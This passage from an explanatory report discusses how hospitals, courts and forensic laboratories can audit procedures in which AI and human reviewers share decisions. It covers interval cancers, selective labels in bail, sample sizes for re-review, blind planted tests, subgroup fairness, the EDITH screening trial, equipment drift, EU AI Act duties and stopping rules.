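A manager can check the first two every week, because they don't depend on knowing the right answer, but they are easy to misread. If the disagreement rate falls from 29% to 22%, the first humans may have improved to 90% accuracy, which would halve the errors on which they and the AI agree. Or they may now share more of the AI's mistakes, which would more than double those errors.

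The rate at which the tie-breaker sides with the AI can also mislead. In screening, a tie-breaker who clears every woman sides against the AI when only the AI flagged her and with it when only the first reader did. If the two kinds of dispute are equally common, the tie-breaker sides with the AI half the time and looks balanced. An auditor should therefore calculate the rate separately for disputes in which the AI's answer was positive and those in which it was negative.

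### Cancers that appear years later

Calculating the three error rates requires knowing the correct answer in each case, and the decision itself often determines whether anyone finds it out. If the screening service recalls a woman, she has further tests, which reveal any false alarm within weeks. If it clears her, she usually has no further test until she notices a symptom or returns for screening three years later.

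In the NHS data from Warren and colleagues, sensitivity with or without the AI was about 92% for cancers found at the original screening, but about half that when cancers found during 39 months of follow-up were included. The early figures also favour the human readers, because they count only cancers that at least one reader had flagged.

Long follow-up works only if the records are complete. At both centres in that study, the screening database held fewer interval cancers than a national system reported, so the researchers had to add cases from other years. A screening service should link its records to a cancer registry, which also covers women who have moved or had treatment elsewhere.

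Reviewers can help separate missed cancers from those that weren't visible on the scan, but they shouldn't know which women had cancer. The service can mix those women's old scans with scans from women who stayed healthy and ask the reviewers to read them all as usual.

### Defendants who stay in jail

Waiting doesn't help when a defendant is detained, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. Even for defendants who are released, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes rearrest and failure to appear as proxy outcomes, which only stand in for what a court wants to know.

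Suppose a tree labels 300 of 1,000 defendants high-risk and the court detains them. Police later rearrest 105 of the other 700. The tree was wrong about those 105, but it could have been wrong about none to all of the 300 in jail. Its accuracy is therefore between 59.5% and 89.5%.

Analysts often fill this gap with assumptions. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases. When a judge had denied bail, only 0.01% of cases ended in a failure to appear, typically because of an extreme event such as an escape or a death. They trained models to predict failure to appear in five ways, each with a different assumption about what detained people would have done. They assumed that all of them would have come to court, assumed that none would, left their cases out, gave extra weight to released people who had seemed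 likely to be detained, or assigned them the outcomes of similar released people.

Nobody can verify any of these assumptions, yet the choice between them sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. The problem is worse if judges acted on something that isn't in the file, such as how a defendant behaved at the hearing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then give only a range of possible error rates.

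Differences between judges can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Lakkaraju and colleagues that used the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. A court could do the same by assigning tie-breakers at random. Suppose a strict tie-breaker releases 20 of every 100 disputed defendants and police rearrest three of them, while a lenient one releases 60 and police rearrest 15. If the lenient tie-breaker would also have released everyone the strict one did, then police rearrested 12 of the 40 people whom only the strict one would have detained, and the other 70% had no rearrest. This works only for disputed cases, because tie-breakers never see the agreed ones.

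A randomised trial can compare whole procedures, including those agreed cases. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) discusses a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for decisions like bail. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to its ordinary procedure and 1,000 to the tree. We can treat the score as a prediction of what each person would do if released. The number who would stay out of trouble, $N$, is unknown but should be about the same in both groups.

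If the ordinary procedure releases 750 people, of whom 640 stay out of trouble, and the tree releases 700, of whom 610 do, then they needlessly detain $N - 640$ and $N - 610$ people respectively. Whatever $N$ is, the tree needlessly detains about 30 more people. It also releases 20 fewer who get into trouble, 90 instead of 110. The court can use these differences to decide whether the change was worth making, even though it still doesn't know the total number of needless detentions.

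### Re-reviewing agreed cases

Where a later reviewer can establish the right answer, an organisation can estimate agreed errors by re-reviewing a random sample. If the true error rate is $p$ and the auditor wants to be within $m$ of it with 95% confidence, the number of reviews needed is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

Estimating the running example's 4.2% to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,550 reviews, which a large clinic could manage. Screening is much harder to audit because missed cancers are rare. If the first reader and the AI miss cancer in 2 of every 1,000 women whom they both clear, estimating the rate to within 0.5 per 1,000 takes about 30,700 reviews. The service in GEMINI screened 17,421 women in about seven months, so it would need more than a year to complete that many reviews, even if it re-reviewed everyone.

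The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If another person with 80% accuracy re-reviewed the agreed cases in the running example and made independent errors, they would dispute 22.5% of the decisions, and only about 15% of those disputes would expose a real error. An audit that counted every dispute as a mistake would overstate the error rate more than fivefold. The clinic needs better evidence to settle these cases, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

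Gathering that evidence would put some healthy women through unnecessary tests. If reviewers wrongly flagged 3% of healthy women, an audit of 30,700 would recall about 920 of them and could find at most about 61 cancers. Linking records to a cancer registry is slower but avoids those tests.

A service can reduce the number of reviews by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose the tenth of agreed negatives with the highest AI scores contains 60% of the missed cancers. If the service takes about 29% of its sample from that tenth and weights the results to match the whole population, it needs about 21,900 reviews instead of 30,700. The sample still has to include low-scoring scans, because the audit would otherwise never find missed cancers where the AI rated cancer least likely.

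### Planted cases with known answers

Real casework lacks ground truth, but a forensic laboratory can create test cases with known answers. Its quality team takes prints from volunteers, prepares them to look like real evidence and submits them through the normal channels, so that examiners don't know they are taking a test.

The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas has done this since 2015. Hundl and colleagues at the centre reported in 2020 that it had submitted 973 blind samples by the end of 2018, in fields that included fingerprints, firearms and toxicology. Staff had completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) reviewed 376 prints from about two and a half years of the centre's blind fingerprint tests. Examiners made no false identifications. But when the true source was in the database, only about 42% of searches returned that person as a candidate,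 which a test of the examiners alone would not have shown.

A small number of tests without errors is weak evidence that the false-match rate is low. If examiners make no false matches in $n$ planted comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. So 300 error-free results are consistent with a false-match rate of 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The planted pairs also need to include close look-alikes from large databases, because a laboratory could score perfectly on easier pairs and still repeat the Mayfield error.

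Planted cases are especially useful for the tree because an auditor can choose ones that the AI is known to get wrong. On these cases, only the first human can prevent an agreed error. In the running example, the first human should get about 80% of them right, and a much lower score would show that they tend to make the same mistakes as the AI.

Hospitals could plant old scans with known outcomes in the same way, but each scan would need a convincing fake patient record, and the software would have to remove both before anyone sent a letter. Hospitals should also plant only a few, because a higher apparent cancer rate might make readers more suspicious than usual. Where eight women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, planting two more cancers per 1,000 scans raises the apparent rate by a quarter.

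### What a fairness audit can find

The tree could be accurate on average and still fail one group, so an auditor should calculate every measure by age, sex, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics. These groups quickly become too small for precise estimates. Even in the large study by Warren and colleagues, 25 of the 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 women with cancer. They saw no notable differences between the human arm and the AI arm, but with 300 cancers, a sensitivity of about 50% has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way.

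One of the two groups in which the AI arm had lower sensitivity was women scanned on Siemens machines. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, but the group had only 35 cancers, so this amounts to two women. The interval ran from 14.3 points worse to no difference. A plausible cause is that Siemens images made up just 0.9% of the AI's training data, although Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. The result is too weak to show that the AI works badly on Siemens machines, but it is a good reason to collect more data before using the AI on them.

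Bigger samples help, but they have to be very large. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 cancers. Black women made up 9% of the study, and about 16 in every 1,000 women of all ethnicities had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. At those rates, a service would have to screen roughly 270,000 women to include 384 Black women with cancer. The number would usually be higher outside London, where Black women are a smaller share of the population. An auditor who tests 29 groups separately at the usual 5% level should also expect one or two false alarms.

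Disagreement rates can give an earlier warning because an auditor doesn't have to wait for any diagnosis to measure them. At the centre that sent only disputed cases to arbitration, the first reader and the AI disagreed on 9.4% of women. With 4,000 women in a group, an auditor could estimate a rate like that to within about 0.9 percentage points. A higher rate in one group shows where to re-review more cases, though not whether the AI or the reader is at fault.

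More data won't fix biased labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone can't separate label bias from real differences between groups. If doctors order fewer biopsies for one group of women, fewer of that group's missed cancers will be found, and the tree will look safer for them than it is. Rearrest data have a similar bias if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. An auditor can compare the label with another outcome, such as cancer deaths, or check a small set of records in much more detail.

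### EDITH as an audit

The largest test of these ideas in screening, the EDITH trial, has just started and has no results yet. When the government announced it in early 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI systems would be tested from April. Recruitment did not begin until November 2026, in Cambridge and with four AI companies, according to The New Statesman. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that the trial was under way.

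The trial's ISRCTN registration plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will randomly assign its clinic days in equal shares to three arms:

- In the control arm, two human experts read each scan as usual.
- In the first AI arm, the AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the human may have missed.
- In the second AI arm, the AI sorts the scans before anyone reads them. One expert reads a low-risk scan and two read a high-risk one, with the AI's result available to them. Scans with very high scores always go to arbitration.

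The first AI arm is the closest to a hybrid confirmation tree. It may not be identical, because according to the registration at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This suggests one reader and the AI can't recall a woman by themselves.

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement and accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Zhang reports that the UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so these thresholds would mean about 2,100 more cancers detected and up to 4,200 more recalls annually.

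Besides arbitration rates and workload, EDITH will record AI failures and interval cancers within three years. It will also track how readers' behaviour varies with their experience, the length of a reading session and the AI's threshold. If the AI cannot read a scan, two humans will read it and the woman will still be counted in her assigned arm, so the results will describe the whole service. GEMINI and the study by Warren and colleagues left such women out of their main results.

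With 220,000 women per arm and about three interval cancers per 1,000, the trial could estimate the difference between two arms to within about 0.3 per 1,000. The real margin will be somewhat wider because women screened on the same day share equipment and readers. The estimate should still be precise enough to show whether AI leaves many more cancers unfound. But the researchers will do the main analysis before they have counted interval cancers. Recruitment is registered to end in November 2028, with four more years of follow-up, so the full results may not be available before late 2032. Recruitment started about six months later than the registered date.

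Two features of the design will make the results harder to interpret. Each centre will use only one AI system, so a poor result might reflect the system or the centre. The researchers will try to separate the two in a study near the end of the trial, by running the different systems on its mammograms. Each centre will also run all three arms, probably with many of the same readers. If working with AI changes how people read without it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested it might, the control arm won't show how they would have performed if they had never used it.

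The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes the AI as already tested and found to be as accurate as a human. The EDITH trial adds evidence about the AI working with NHS readers and arbiters. It also aims to develop a method of post-market surveillance, continued checks after the AI enters routine use. The NHS would need that method even if the trial went well, because the AI, the scanners and the staff will change afterwards.

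### Drift after equipment changes

An AI's performance can change even if its own software stays the same. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade altered the performance of a screening AI. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site and in the same setting. de Vries and colleagues thought that natural variation or a change in the mammography machines' software might explain the increase. They paused further equipment changes during the study, but a hospital can't postpone such changes indefinitely.

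The share of scans that the AI flags is a useful warning sign because a service can track it without ground truth. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.0% to 14.6%, a service would need about 7,300 scans from before the change and 7,300 from after it. The GEMINI service screens about 7,300 women in roughly three months. A manager should compare similar groups of women, since a change in their average age could also change the rate.

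A hospital can test a new version of the AI on stored scans with known outcomes before installing it. This doesn't work for a new scanner, because the new machine didn't process the stored scans. GEMINI's researchers suggest scanning realistic breast phantoms, which are physical models, before and after an upgrade. If the AI's score for the same phantom changes, the hospital knows that the equipment is responsible. Phantoms can't represent every kind of breast or cancer, so the hospital should also return to having two humans read every scan for the first few weeks after a major upgrade.

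Anyone who adjusts the threshold afterwards needs separate data to test it. Google used 10,000 cases from each of the two NHS centres to choose its thresholds, and Warren and colleagues excluded those women from the evaluation. If they had tested the AI on the same cases, its results would probably have looked better than they would on new patients.

### Legal duties and who does the audit

The EU's AI Act will require some of this monitoring. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the time of each search, the database used, the images that produced a match and the people who verified it. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Article 73 generally gives them up to 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter deadlines for the most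 severe ones. Much of the reporting for medical AI falls under medical device law instead.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to monitor the AI and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, to inform the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. Police must also report each year on their use of face searches in recorded footage. These rules apply to AI in policing and the courts from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. The Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, but since June 2025 makers of medical devices there have had stronger duties to monitor their products once they are in use.

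The AI Act leaves two gaps for an organisation that uses the tree. It requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a missed cancer may take three years to appear. Its duties also focus on the AI, so a developer could comply fully without knowing that tie-breakers were dismissing most of the AI's correct warnings. The hospital or court therefore has to audit the procedure as a whole.

Neither the developer nor the organisation using the system should be the only auditor. The developer wants to sell the system, and a hospital that has cut its second readers may be reluctant to find that it still needs them. GEMINI kept its analysis in a secure workspace separate from the vendor, although people who worked for the vendor co-wrote the paper. A routine audit should go further and give an outside body the raw logs and the power to choose which cases to re-review. In England, the NHS screening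 quality assurance service could do this for mammography, and the Forensic Science Regulator could oversee it for laboratories. Courts have no obvious equivalent, so a legislature might need to appoint independent researchers and guarantee them access to the data.

### When to stop

An organisation should write its stopping rules before it uses the tree on real cases. Some failures justify an immediate stop without any statistics, because they mean people are no longer following the approved procedure. These include software that treats a missing AI answer as a negative, a screen that shows the first human the AI's output, and a threshold that someone changed without testing or approval.

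Slower failures need numerical limits that match the amount of data available. Suppose a service normally finds nine cancers per 1,000 women and wants to stop if the rate falls to eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, it would need data on about 132,000 women before it and 132,000 after. Screening 132,000 women would take the GEMINI service more than four years, but the whole UK programme does it in just over three weeks. A national body should therefore enforce this limit, while local managers watch for sudden changes in disagreement, recall and AI failure rates.

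Frequent checks can also cause false alarms. If a manager makes 12 independent monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 46%. A sensible rule might be to do extra re-reviews after a first alarm and stop the system only if they confirm the problem. In forensic identification, where one false match can put someone in jail, a single confirmed error should be enough to pause the procedure until the laboratory finds the cause.

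Stopping is only realistic if people can take over. A screening service needs enough qualified readers to go back to double reading at short notice, and a court needs enough judges to hear the cases that the tree would have settled. The organisation also has to use its logs to identify every earlier case with the same AI version, threshold or equipment fault, so that a second human can re-examine them. If a laboratory finds that its AI and its examiners have been making the same mistake, it should tell the prosecution and the defence in every affected case, including those that ended in a guilty plea.
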